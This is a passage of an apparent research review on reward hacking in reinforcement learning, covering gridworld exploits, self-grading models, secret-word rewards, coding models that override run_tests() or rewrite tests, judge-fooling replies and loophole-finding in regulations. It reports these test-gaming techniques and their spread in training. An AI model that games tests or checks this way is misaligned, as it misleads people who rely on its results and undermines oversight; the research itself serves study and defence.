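Too little exploration can therefore leave an agent stuck with a poor strategy, as in Island Navigation. Under-exploration doesn't explain the results in Boat Race, and it only partly explains those in Absent Supervisor. Even in Island Navigation, where more exploration could have helped most, neither the finer-grained algorithm nor the small entropy bonus kept the models out of the water.

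### Capability and sudden shifts

In Absent Supervisor, the larger model earned more proxy reward and more true reward than the smaller ones, because the best policy for the proxy also earns more true reward than always taking the shortcut. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with faulty rewards and varied the agents' capability through model size, action precision, observation noise and training length. Here, by contrast, more capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward than weaker ones.

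In some cases, agents past a certain level of capability switched abruptly to a qualitatively different behaviour, and their true reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions and warn that they make monitoring difficult, since a weaker agent's good behaviour may give no indication of how a slightly stronger one will behave.

None of the four measures is exploration itself. Longer training gives an agent more chances to find an exploit, and more precise actions let it try things that an agent with coarser actions cannot. But a larger model might be better at carrying out an exploit that smaller models had already tried and failed to benefit from. The results are consistent with exploration playing a role, but they don't isolate its effect.

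### Models that grade themselves

A model that sets its own reward barely needs to explore to find an exploit. In Africa and Ting's experiments, a model answers a question and then grades its answer between 0 and 1. Suppose its best honest work is worth r < 1. If the grade is the reward, giving itself full marks earns at least 1 − r more than grading honestly, whatever the answer. Africa and Ting prove that this also holds over a sequence of steps, so long as full marks are always available. The intended behaviour never earns more than the exploit, so a model that explored further would have no reason to return to the intended behaviour.

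Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and writing one-sentence news summaries. In one condition, the model graded its own answers and received the grade as its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of the answer. In a third, the model did not grade itself. The first two conditions used the same prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of giving the model control over its reward.

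Grade inflation here is the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it did not. Control over the reward added about 0.37, and the rest was overconfidence that existed without any incentive. Because of that overconfidence, high grades were already common, so training had plenty of them to reinforce. On the film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, inflation was about 0.20 with control over the reward and close to zero or negative without it.

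Mistral-7B inflated its grades but kept an accuracy of about 0.75 on arithmetic, whereas Llama-3.1-8B mostly abandoned the task when its grades set its reward. Africa and Ting suggest that a sufficiently capable model may treat good work and generous grading as separate ways to get reward. However, the reward gives no incentive for good work, because a nonsense answer graded 1 gets the same reward as a good answer graded 1.

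### When the intended behaviour pays more

Agents sometimes choose an exploit that earns less reward than the intended behaviour, even when they explore a great deal. One of Leike and colleagues' grids has a flask of whisky on the direct path to a pile of gold. Drinking it gives the agent 5 points but makes 90 percent of its later actions random, so reaching the gold takes much longer. Rainbow learned to drink the whisky because its learning rule values each state as if the agent will follow the best policy from there. After drinking, the best policy is still to walk straight to the gold, but the agent can no longer follow it. A version that learned from the actions it actually took avoided the flask.

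Metoyer examined this kind of failure in more detail, using an intrinsic reward modelled on hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows slightly at every step and falls when the agent satisfies it. The total drive, D, is the sum of their squares, and the agent's bonus at each step is the amount by which D falls. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate values cancel:

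(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75

The agent can collect at most 0.75 in bonuses, however it behaves, because D starts at 3 × 0.5² and cannot fall below zero.

In the main task, DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Solving the task in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest route, gives a reward of about 0.98, plus any bonuses. Metoyer then added an action that resets all three needs to zero. An agent that never solves the task can earn at most 0.75, whether or not it uses the reset. On each of 200 sampled layouts, an agent that used the reset once or twice and then solved the task would earn at least 1.46, even after discounting.

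Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits the size of each policy update. With the reset available, they nevertheless learned DoorKey in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and all 20 without it. In one DoorKey setting, agents trained on the task reward alone succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the bonus raised this to 20, but also adding the reset, which let the agent trigger the bonus directly, reduced it to 1.

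Too little exploration does not explain this failure well. The agents acted almost at random throughout training, with a median entropy of 1.84 to 1.94 against a maximum of 1.95 for seven actions. They reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs, for the first time after a median of about 27,000 steps out of 2 million. But few of them ever learned to reach it reliably, even for a while, because training did not reinforce the behavior enough.

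Metoyer proposed an explanation but did not test it. An agent that presses buttons at random uses the reset so often that its needs stay low, and it earns almost the full 0.75. The trained agents earned 93 to 96 percent of that limit. Because relief from the reset is frequent and the reward for solving the task is rare, the algorithm may mostly learn when to press the reset button.

A large enough penalty for pressing the reset solved the problem. In the setting where agents had succeeded in 1 of 20 runs, a penalty of 0.01 per press raised this to 3, and a penalty of 0.1 raised it to 20. Metoyer had expected only 3 successes with the larger penalty. At 0.01, agents in the median run pressed the reset 27 times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.27, and still made a net gain. At 0.1, the same presses would have incurred a penalty of 2.70, far more than the bonus could offset. With the larger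 penalty, agents took longer to learn than they did without the reset, and in 7 of the 20 runs they still used it at least once per episode on average.

Metoyer also tested directly whether agents settle on an exploit because they find it before the goal. Without the reset, some agents farmed the bonus by repeatedly dropping and picking up the key, even though this earned less than solving the task. Farming became more common as the needs grew faster, occurring in none of 20 runs at 1/160 per step, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. Metoyer then repeated the 1/40 runs but started agents in the goal room early in training, so that they would find the intended reward easily. Metoyer predicted that at most 4 of 20 runs would still end in farming, but 10 did.

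Farming disappeared only when Metoyer turned off advantage normalization, which rescales the advantages in each batch much as GRPO does within a group. Across several bonus sizes at the 1/40 growth rate, farming fell from 27 of 60 runs to none. But without normalization, agents trained on the task reward alone never learned DoorKey.

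## How rare a loophole can be and still take over training

In the gridworlds, the loopholes were a few moves from where the agent started, so even crude exploration reached them. A language model may use a loophole in one answer in a thousand, or in none that anyone has seen. Researchers can estimate this rate by sampling the model many times before this training, then train it with the loophole available and record how quickly the model's use of it increases.

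### A secret reward for one word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a simple experiment of this kind. The company had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model, write stories about an ancient forest. The training code added a hidden reward whenever a story contained a particular word, and the prompt did not mention the word. The company tested each word in a separate run of 100 training steps, with 128 stories per step.

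| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories had it | Steps predicted by steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | – |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 28 |

The last column is a simple calculation that was not part of the experiment. It assumes that each step multiplies the word's odds (the share of stories with the word divided by the share without it) by a constant factor. A factor of about 1.25 fits "forgotten" and "midnight" well, but the three rarer words took much longer than the calculation predicts. Prime Intellect's explanation is that an early search phase takes up most of the time when a word is rare. At 0.16 percent, "Tuesday" would appear in about one story every five steps.

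The figures for the rarest words are rough. All six shares are whole multiples of 1/640, which suggests that Prime Intellect sampled 640 stories. If so, the base rate for "Tuesday" comes from one story and the rate for "copper" from two, so the true rates could be several times higher or lower.

The words also differ in how well they suit a forest story. Rewarding "copper" barely changed the rest of the text, since a key or a leaf can be copper. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than 5 percentage points, and "iron" rose by 20 points. The model apparently wrote a different kind of story to fit the word in, which may have slowed the hack as much as the word's rarity did.

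Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity makes a hack safe. The experiment supports this only for hacks that appear in at least about one answer in 640. A word with a base rate of one in a million would have had about a 1 percent chance of appearing once in a run's 12,800 stories.

A hack that is already common takes over with far less training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 56.2 percent of the answers that an automatic checker accepted were wrong before reinforcement learning began. Training with GRPO on 320 answers per run raised that share to 97.8 percent and lowered the share of all answers that were correct from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. Both changes occurred in all five runs.

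### When the honest task offers nothing to learn

Prime Intellect next gave the model a task with explicit rules. It had to write about the benefits of exercise in exactly five sentences, without commas, in lowercase, and so on. The secret word was now "silver", and the total reward was a weighted average:

total reward = (1 − w) × honest score + w × hidden reward

The hidden reward is 1 if the answer contains "silver" and 0 otherwise, and w is its weight. Prime Intellect kept the prompt and the secret word the same and changed only how the code calculated the honest score.

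| Scoring of the rules | Honest score during training | Steps until half the answers had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule must be met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking grew fastest when the honest task was too hard for the model, and next fastest when the model already got full scores on it. In both cases, the answers in a group get nearly the same honest score, so differences in reward come almost entirely from the secret word. Prime Intellect calls this competition between gradients, the signals the training algorithm uses to adjust the model.

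Under GRPO's normalization, variation in the rest of the reward can weaken the training signal for a loophole. Suppose one of 16 answers contains the secret word, which adds 0.2 to its reward. If the rest of the reward is the same for all 16, the answer with the word gets the full advantage of a lone success, 3.87. If the rest of the reward is instead 0.4 for eight answers and 0.8 for the other eight, the advantage is 1.78 when the word is in one of the better answers and −0.06 when it is in one of the worse ones. Most of the update then goes towards writing better answers.

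All five settings still reached the halfway mark, and Prime Intellect reports only one number for each, so a gap of a few steps could be due to chance. But other evidence points the same way. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) describes hacking that rebounds when reward is scarce, in a task where the model can manipulate its environment.

The competition between rewards also explains how a rule against a hack can backfire. Prime Intellect added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v", so that using "silver" would lower the model's honest score. The rule instead made hacking easier. Many ordinary words contain a "v", and once the model could no longer improve its honest score, it could gain only the hidden reward.

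Instructing the model in the prompt not to write about metals or metallic colours did not help either. Hacking took off earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64, and in a 3-billion-parameter model at step 53 instead of step 66. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely, and that models this small handle "do not" poorly.

### A coding loophole used once in a thousand attempts

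In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a loophole less artificial than a secret word, one that a programmer could easily leave open by mistake. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 992 medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but does not show the function. If the model's own code defines a function with that name, that function replaces the real tests.

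The model earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, so a hack earns the same reward as a correct solution. The prompt does not encourage hacking, and the researchers did not train the model on examples of it beforehand. The model answers without writing out any reasoning first. In each step, GRPO draws 16 attempts at each of 16 problems.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the untrained model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of attempts. At 256 attempts per step, that is about one every four or five steps, a similar frequency to "Tuesday". Even so, hacks came to outnumber correct solutions in every observed run, within about 80 to 100 steps.

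After training, the model hacked in about 79 percent of attempts at new problems. In another 14 percent, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. Some of its replacement functions did nothing, and others checked only the examples in the problem statement or printed results without comparing them with the right answers. Misunderstanding the prompt probably doesn't explain the hacking, because the model still learned to hack when the prompt made clear that defining the function would override the evaluation. However, the researchers ran that version only once.

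Some responses solved the problem and also replaced the tests, which suggests how such a rare behaviour gets started. A correct solution earns full reward whether or not it also defines run_tests(), so training can reinforce defining the function before the model gains anything by it. When Wong and colleagues excluded every successful hack from the updates, the model still learned to hack in four of ten runs. The number of successful hacks before training can therefore understate how close a model is to hacking.

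Early attempts to reproduce the result had mixed outcomes. One reader who ran the published code without safeguards reported almost no hacking, and the public discussion of that run doesn't identify a cause. Another reader found that the environment worked, but the model in that run was trained partly on answers from a model that already hacked. A larger study by other researchers, which used the same loophole in about 300 runs, provided much stronger confirmation.

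Wong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the problems. The untrained model's average success rate was 20 percent on the standard set and 49 percent on an easier set of the same size. All ten runs on the standard set learned to hack, compared with six of ten on the easier set, where hacking began about 70 steps later. Extending the runs on the easier set from 400 steps to 800 barely changed the hacking rates, so easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking in this case rather than just delaying it.

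This is compatible with Prime Intellect's finding that easy tasks encourage hacking, because those tasks gave full marks from the start. A model that solves 49 percent of its problems still has plenty of room to improve and enough honest successes to learn from.

Partial credit did little to prevent hacking. When the reward was proportional to the number of tests passed, the first 50 hacks had a smaller advantage on average, because the other attempts in the group scored higher. Hacking started slightly later, but the delay was not statistically significant, and the final hacking rates were about the same.

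### Predicting when hacking takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) examines whether researchers can predict the onset of hacking before starting a training run. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of all rollouts are hacks. The data come from 325 runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters, with more than 19 million rollouts in total. All but 20 of the runs used the run_tests() loophole.

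SimHack simulates the model's behaviour instead of its billions of parameters. For each training problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else. For the run_tests() loophole, the starting values come from 1,024 attempts at each problem by the untrained model. In each simulated step, SimHack takes the problems scheduled for that step, samples outcomes from their probabilities, and calculates each outcome's advantage roughly as GRPO would. It then updates the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the batch.

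The update works on the logarithm of the ratio between hacks and "anything else". Let Δ be the total change in this logarithm since training began. Leaving out a smoothing term, each step changes it as follows:

new Δ = (1 + ηA) × Δ + ηb

Here η depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. b is the new contribution from the current batch, and A makes the accumulated change grow or shrink. When Δ reaches 0.69, the ratio of hacks to other failures has doubled, and at 6.9 it has grown about a thousandfold. The simulator tracks correct solutions in the same way.

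Behaviour also spreads between problems through A and b. For each problem and behaviour, SimHack learns "sender" numbers, which describe how strongly an outcome on that problem affects the others, and "receiver" numbers, which describe how strongly that problem responds to outcomes on the others. Combining one problem's sender numbers with another's receiver numbers gives the effect of the first on the second. A single reinforced hack can therefore raise the probability of hacking on hundreds of other problems. Without this spread, the model would have to discover the loophole separately on each problem.

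Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the onset for the larger model under eight training recipes not used in the fit. A recipe covers the starting model, the order of the problems, the number of rollouts and the learning rate. The predicted median onset differed from the real one by 11.3 percent on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

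For comparison, Deng and colleagues estimated each recipe's onset from five real runs of that recipe and checked the estimate against five others. The average error was 23.5 percent, more than twice SimHack's. Onset varies greatly between runs that differ only in their random draws, so one or two runs are weak evidence of how safe a recipe is.

The average error makes both methods look slightly more accurate than they are, because it includes the recipe with a lower learning rate, where both have an error of exactly zero. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9 percent and the five-run estimate's is 26.9 percent, so the comparison still favours SimHack. The zero errors would occur if the typical run with that recipe never reached onset, because Deng and colleagues then record the last step of training as the onset. If so, a learning rate less than half as high was enough to keep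 hacking from becoming dominant within the run. A difference in settings might also explain the reader's run with almost no hacking.

SimHack learns from earlier runs in which the model hacked and a detector recognized the hacks, so it can predict when a known loophole will take over training but cannot reveal an unknown one.

### How rollouts and problem order change the onset

Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 could make hacking start earlier in training. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a higher chance of sampling a rare hack. This is some of the clearest evidence that more exploration speeds up discovery of a loophole, because the starting model and the problems stay the same. However, they measured onset in training steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per problem contains four times as many attempts as a step with 16. Hacking may therefore start at an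 earlier step without starting after fewer attempts.

Training on easy problems before hard ones, a common way to speed up learning, also made hacking start earlier than many of the other orderings did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when honest solutions are too rare to compete with hacks. This is compatible with Wong and colleagues' findings, because their easier set replaced hard problems, while an easy-first order only postpones them.

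Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to evaluate orderings they had designed by hand to delay hacking, and ran real training with the four that had the most promising predictions. On average, hacking began 96.6 percent later than with four standard orderings. The model's rate of honest solutions before onset was also 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. The standard orderings included an easy-first one and one that put the most hackable problems first, so the gain over a random ordering may be smaller. All eight orderings used the same problems, so the delay did not come from removing the most hackable ones.

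Deng and colleagues also used the sender numbers to identify which problems are most likely to spread hacking, using a second loophole. In this one, the prompt shows a few example tests, and a solution that passes only those tests still earns full reward. One of the highest-ranked problems is to count the ways to colour a grid. The model's program returned memorized answers for three grid sizes and 0 for everything else.

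Such memorized answers were much rarer before training than ordinary faulty programs that happened to pass the examples, but they eventually dominated. A list of a model's most frequent exploits before training could therefore miss the one that takes over.

### Why base rate predicts onset in one study but not the other

Prime Intellect found that a word's base rate largely predicted how fast it spread, at least for base rates above 1 percent. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher hacking rate before training could take substantially longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. The results differ mainly because the studies held different things constant.

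Prime Intellect compared words within one model, on one prompt and with one set of training settings, so base rate was the main difference between runs. Deng and colleagues compared different starting models and recipes across hundreds of problems, where an average base rate doesn't show which problems the hacks occur on, how often the model solves those problems honestly, or how easily the hacks spread to other problems. Prime Intellect's other experiment supports this explanation. With the same model, prompt and secret word, a change in the honest score moved the halfway mark from step 38 to step 77.

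The learning algorithm also affects how readily a model learns to hack its reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three algorithms using an easily exploited reward. With 2-billion-parameter models, GRPO was the slowest to reach high reward and the most resistant to hacking. At 8 billion parameters, a GRPO variant called DAPO was about as resistant as GRPO. RLOO was vulnerable at both sizes.

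The paper attributes GRPO's resistance to its normalization, which dilutes extreme rewards. GRPO divides by the group's spread, so a lone success gets the same advantage whether its reward is one point higher or a hundred. RLOO does not, so a very large reward keeps its full effect. The division also makes a small reward count for more when nothing else varies, as it did for the secret word, so GRPO may not resist loopholes with small rewards.

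A low base rate thus tends to delay hacking, but the length of the delay depends on the rest of the recipe.

### Warning signs before hacking appears

If hacking can stay rare for a hundred steps and then spread quickly, developers need a signal other than the hacking rate. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for one while training a 14-billion-parameter coding model against a set of tests with three loopholes. One loophole let the model return an object that counts as equal to anything.

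At regular points in training, Beigi and colleagues showed the model the same set of honest, hacked and simply wrong solutions. They asked the model whether each solution was correct, whether a limited checker would accept it, and how it might pass the checker despite being wrong. Two other language models graded the answers.

The model's score for assessing correctness passed a set threshold at about step 27, its score for predictions about the checker at step 47, and its score for explaining exploits at step 103. Sustained hacking, meaning hacks in at least a quarter of rollouts at two consecutive checks, began only at about step 164.

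A combined score also helped forecast hacking among checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training) with similarly low hacking rates. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5 percent of rollouts were hacks, those with a high combined score had an average hacking rate of 37 percent after 20 more steps, compared with 5 percent for those with a low score. Low-scoring checkpoints that were already hacking 15 to 30 percent of the time reached only 25 percent.

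At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82 percent of its hacked solutions as correct. By step 200, it identified 74 percent of its hacked solutions as wrong. This is consistent with the model first finding an exploit by chance and only later representing it as a way around the checker.

Beigi and colleagues also found that a low hacking rate can be misleading once a model has learned to hack. They took a model that hacked in about 40 percent of rollouts and trained it on accurate tests for 80 steps, which reduced the rate to 3 percent. When they brought back the faulty tests, the model returned to sustained hacking in 22 steps instead of 164. Some of this speed may come from starting at 3 percent. But the model's answers to the three questions had hardly changed during training on the accurate tests, so it had probably kept much of what it had learned about the loopholes.

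In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, larger models hacked more often. The final hacking rate was 8 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 48 percent at 7 billion parameters and 65 percent at 14 billion. Even smaller models learned to hack in other experiments. Prime Intellect's 1-billion-parameter model learned to use secret words, and Deng and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter model learned to replace its tests. The loopholes that Beigi and colleagues planted were probably harder for a small model to work out.

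Other signals give less warning. Prime Intellect found that the hidden reward varied most within a group of answers at almost the same moment that hacking took off. This is expected because a reward that is either 0 or 1 varies most when half the answers score 1, and by then hacking is already common.

EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate how often a model would produce exploits that were still too rare to appear in ordinary samples. It trained a copy of the model to produce exploits, used the copy's reasoning to begin the original model's answers, and counted how often an exploit followed. It then corrected for how unlikely the original model was to write those openings itself. For example, if half of these answers contain an exploit, but the original model is only one ten-thousandth as likely as the copy to write the openings, the estimated rate is 0.005 percent. Early in training,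 the method underestimated the true rates by orders of magnitude, so a low estimate is a poor reason to rule out an exploit.

Beigi and colleagues tested their questions on hacks they already knew about, so it is still unknown whether similar questions would give warning of an exploit that nobody has thought of.

### Rediscovering loopholes in real regulations

The loopholes discussed so far were flaws in a checker or secret bonuses. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same kind of training would uncover loopholes in laws and institutional rules. They built 72 simulated settings, including 32 based on real rules whose loopholes regulators or companies had later closed, and removed the fixes from those 32.

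The model, Qwen3-30B, is given the rules and the simulation's scoring method, and writes a plan to score as highly as possible. It isn't told to look for loopholes. A second language model translates the plan into actions, works out their consequences and calculates the score. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a new rule to close it and adds that rule to the next prompt. Plans that break an added rule get no reward, so the model has to keep finding something new, which gives it an incentive to explore that most language-model training lacks.

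In the airline-ticket setting, the simulated traveller earns a point for each dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. One plan was to buy a cheaper ticket with a connection at the real destination and skip the last flight. The traveller would take only hand luggage, because checked bags would travel on, and would not link a frequent-flyer account to the booking. Liu and colleagues judged that this plan matched nine of the ten fixes they had removed.

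Across the 32 historical settings, the trained model rediscovered 61.25 percent of the known loopholes on average. Liu and colleagues gave the same number of attempts to three methods that involved no training. Sampling all the attempts from the untrained model at once found 53.75 percent, an evolutionary search over plans found 53.44 percent, and repeatedly prompting the model with the growing list of closed loopholes found 42.81 percent.

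Most of these loopholes were therefore already within reach of the untrained model, and training beat the best alternative by 7.5 percentage points. Some may have appeared in the model's pretraining data, since they came from news reports, forums and policy documents. Training directly on settings with planted loopholes gave no advantage. The trained model found 51.95 percent of the loopholes in realistic invented settings, against 52.39 percent for evolutionary search. In fictional worlds it found 52.10 percent, against 60.60 percent for plain sampling.

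Training on the historical rules did transfer to the invented settings, however. In both kinds of setting, the best version of that model beat the models trained directly on the planted loopholes by more than 15 percentage points. Memory of particular regulations would not explain that lead.

Another language model checked which plans matched a known loophole. Its results agreed with those of human reviewers in 93 of 100 cases, so matching errors are unlikely to explain the overall result. The simulation is much simpler than a real institution, and Liu and colleagues do not treat the scores as estimates of real economic damage.

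They also tried to keep the model from finding loopholes during training. Making penalties in the scoring up to 20 times larger delayed the first discovery but had little effect on how many loopholes the model eventually found. In three of the settings, limiting exploration by lowering the sampling temperature to 0.3 worked best, reducing the share of known loopholes the model found from 70 to 57 percent.

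## Loopholes that models miss until they are shown them

In Prime Intellect's experiment, a word that initially appeared in only about one story in 640 was in nearly every story after 100 steps. But other researchers have left loopholes open for hundreds of steps and seen little or no hacking. Several of the same models hacked readily once they had seen a few examples, read about the exploit or received a hint in the prompt. They were capable of using the loophole, but they didn't try it often enough for training to reinforce it.

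### A puzzle with an editable test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) made cheating very easy. The model has to combine a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. For example, it can make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10 with 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10. One file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and a second file holds the test. The model has to return both files in full, so it can change the target or rewrite the test to accept anything. The proxy reward depends mainly on whether the returned answer passes the returned test, while the true reward depends on whether that answer solves the original puzzle.

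Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO to train eight openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles instead, even though each run gave the model more than 100,000 attempts.

The researchers next put the six honest models through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. The answers came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues followed the common practice of keeping every answer that passed the test, so the 15,599 answers they kept included roughly 190 cheats, or about 1.2 percent.

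After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Once reinforcement learning began, several learned to cheat within about 100 steps, and the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90 percent during training. The rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat, although it had seen the same examples.

When Khalifa and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the cheating examples, its cheating rate stayed near zero. The examples, rather than fine-tuning in general, therefore caused the cheating. In effect, the smaller models learned loopholes that o4-mini had found by exploring.

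In a further test, the dataset stayed at 2,000 answers, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were cheats. All three 3-billion-parameter models began cheating later with 5 percent than with the larger shares. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80 percent in every case. With 5 percent cheats, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 percent and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40 percent, while both reached between 45 and 52 percent with the larger shares.

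Five percent of 2,000 is 100 cheats, about half as many as in the larger dataset, which had left Llama-3.2-3B with a cheating rate below 20 percent. The share of cheats therefore seems to matter more than their number, although the larger dataset also contained many more honest solutions. Honest examples may also have discouraged a hack that a model could find on its own. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B had learned to cheat in about 60 percent of its answers, three times its rate after fine-tuning with 5 percent cheats.

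The examples also seem to have affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which needed them, nearly always cheated by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered cheating by itself, always changed the target instead. On the puzzle above, it tried three sums, which came to 29, 163 and 175. It suggested that the puzzle might contain an error, wrongly called 175 the closest it could get to 57, and changed the target to 175. Changing the target differs only slightly from failing honestly, so it may be easier to discover by chance than replacing the test.

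What the models learned carried over to other problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave them HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with some of the tests visible. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 percent in the original model to 38 percent after both stages of training. Here the models typically wrote the expected answers into their programs instead of rewriting the test. Another language model labeled the cheats, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial.

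### Able to hack, but only when asked

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a longer series of failures. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own vulnerable checker. Every problem included a clue to its exploit, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message. The group trained Qwen 3 models, mostly with 8 or 14 billion parameters, on these problems. It tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings.

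The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for hacks. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about a fifth as fast as the reward. Even this measure overstated the amount of hacking, because many of the apparent hacks were faulty attempts at a real solution that passed a weak set of tests.

EleutherAI then switched to supervised fine-tuning, using 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, and tested the models on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, each found about 35 percent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited the checker in about 25 percent of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in under 5 percent. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's reluctance to look for exploits unasked explains why its Qwen models learned so slowly under reinforcement learning, though it had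 not run the same training on GPT-OSS.

Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request. One exception was an exploit that replaces the function comparing the program's output with the expected answer. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B showed some ability to find it only after fine-tuning.

### Reading about a hack

Models can also learn about hacks from descriptions. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) adapted a method that Anthropic had used with its own models. They generated about 70,000 artificial news articles, research papers and blog posts describing three ways to cheat on coding tests. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on these documents, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems where all three hacks worked.

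The documents taught the models what the hacks were, but mostly did not make them more likely to hack before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, while neither GPT-OSS model did. When Golechha and colleagues instead described the hacks in the prompt and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most of the settings tried. They removed the loopholes from the comparison runs, so those runs don't show whether the Olmo models would have found the hacks without help.

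In one study, training on 70,000 documents did not lead GPT-OSS to hack without being prompted to, but in another, a few hundred worked examples did. The studies used different problems and exploits, so the comparison is loose. A plausible explanation is that descriptions add to what a model knows, while demonstrations also change what it tends to do.

A later EleutherAI experiment fits this reading. In August 2026, the group trained Qwen3-8B on the same kind of documents, adding some about its own 26 exploits, and released the model as *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*. When asked to hack and given a description of the vulnerable checker, the original model succeeded in 0.9 percent of attempts and the new one in 2.1 percent. The new model mostly used the same three kinds of exploits as the original. It did not learn the exploits that extract leaked answers from the checker, although the documents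 described those too.

Reinforcement learning then made exploits nearly universal within tens of steps when many of the training problems were of those three kinds, but hacking did not take off when few of them were. The spread of hacking therefore depended on both the model's starting habits and the choice of problems.

### Found, but too rarely to spread

A model may also produce a hack a few times in training without learning it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied math problems where another language model judges the answers. Such judges sometimes accept meaningless replies, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave such replies in only 19 of 174,760 attempts. In one 300-step training run with a vulnerable judge, they appeared only 5 times in 76,800 attempts.

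Lyu and colleagues then made the replies more frequent by adding 14 patterns to the fine-tuning data, each at 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They predicted which pattern would spread first from its exposure, the number of rewarded uses expected in each training step:

exposure = attempts per step × share of attempts with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 attempts per step, a pattern that appears in 2 percent of attempts and fools the judge 60 percent of the time has an exposure of about 3. A pattern that appears in 0.2 percent of attempts but always fools the judge has an exposure of about 0.5.

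In the main experiments, 12 runs ended in exploitation. The pattern with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12, while the pattern the judge accepted most often took hold first in only 6. The model had received between 234 and 804 rewards for the highest-exposure pattern before it took hold. At its original rate of producing the pattern, the model would have received fewer than ten rewards in 300 steps, even from a judge that accepted everything.

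No pattern in the main experiments took hold with an exposure below 1.92, but this number should not be applied to other training set-ups. Wong and colleagues' coding model, for example, started with about 0.2 hacks per step and was hacking routinely within 100 steps. Problem difficulty also matters, since Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy ones.

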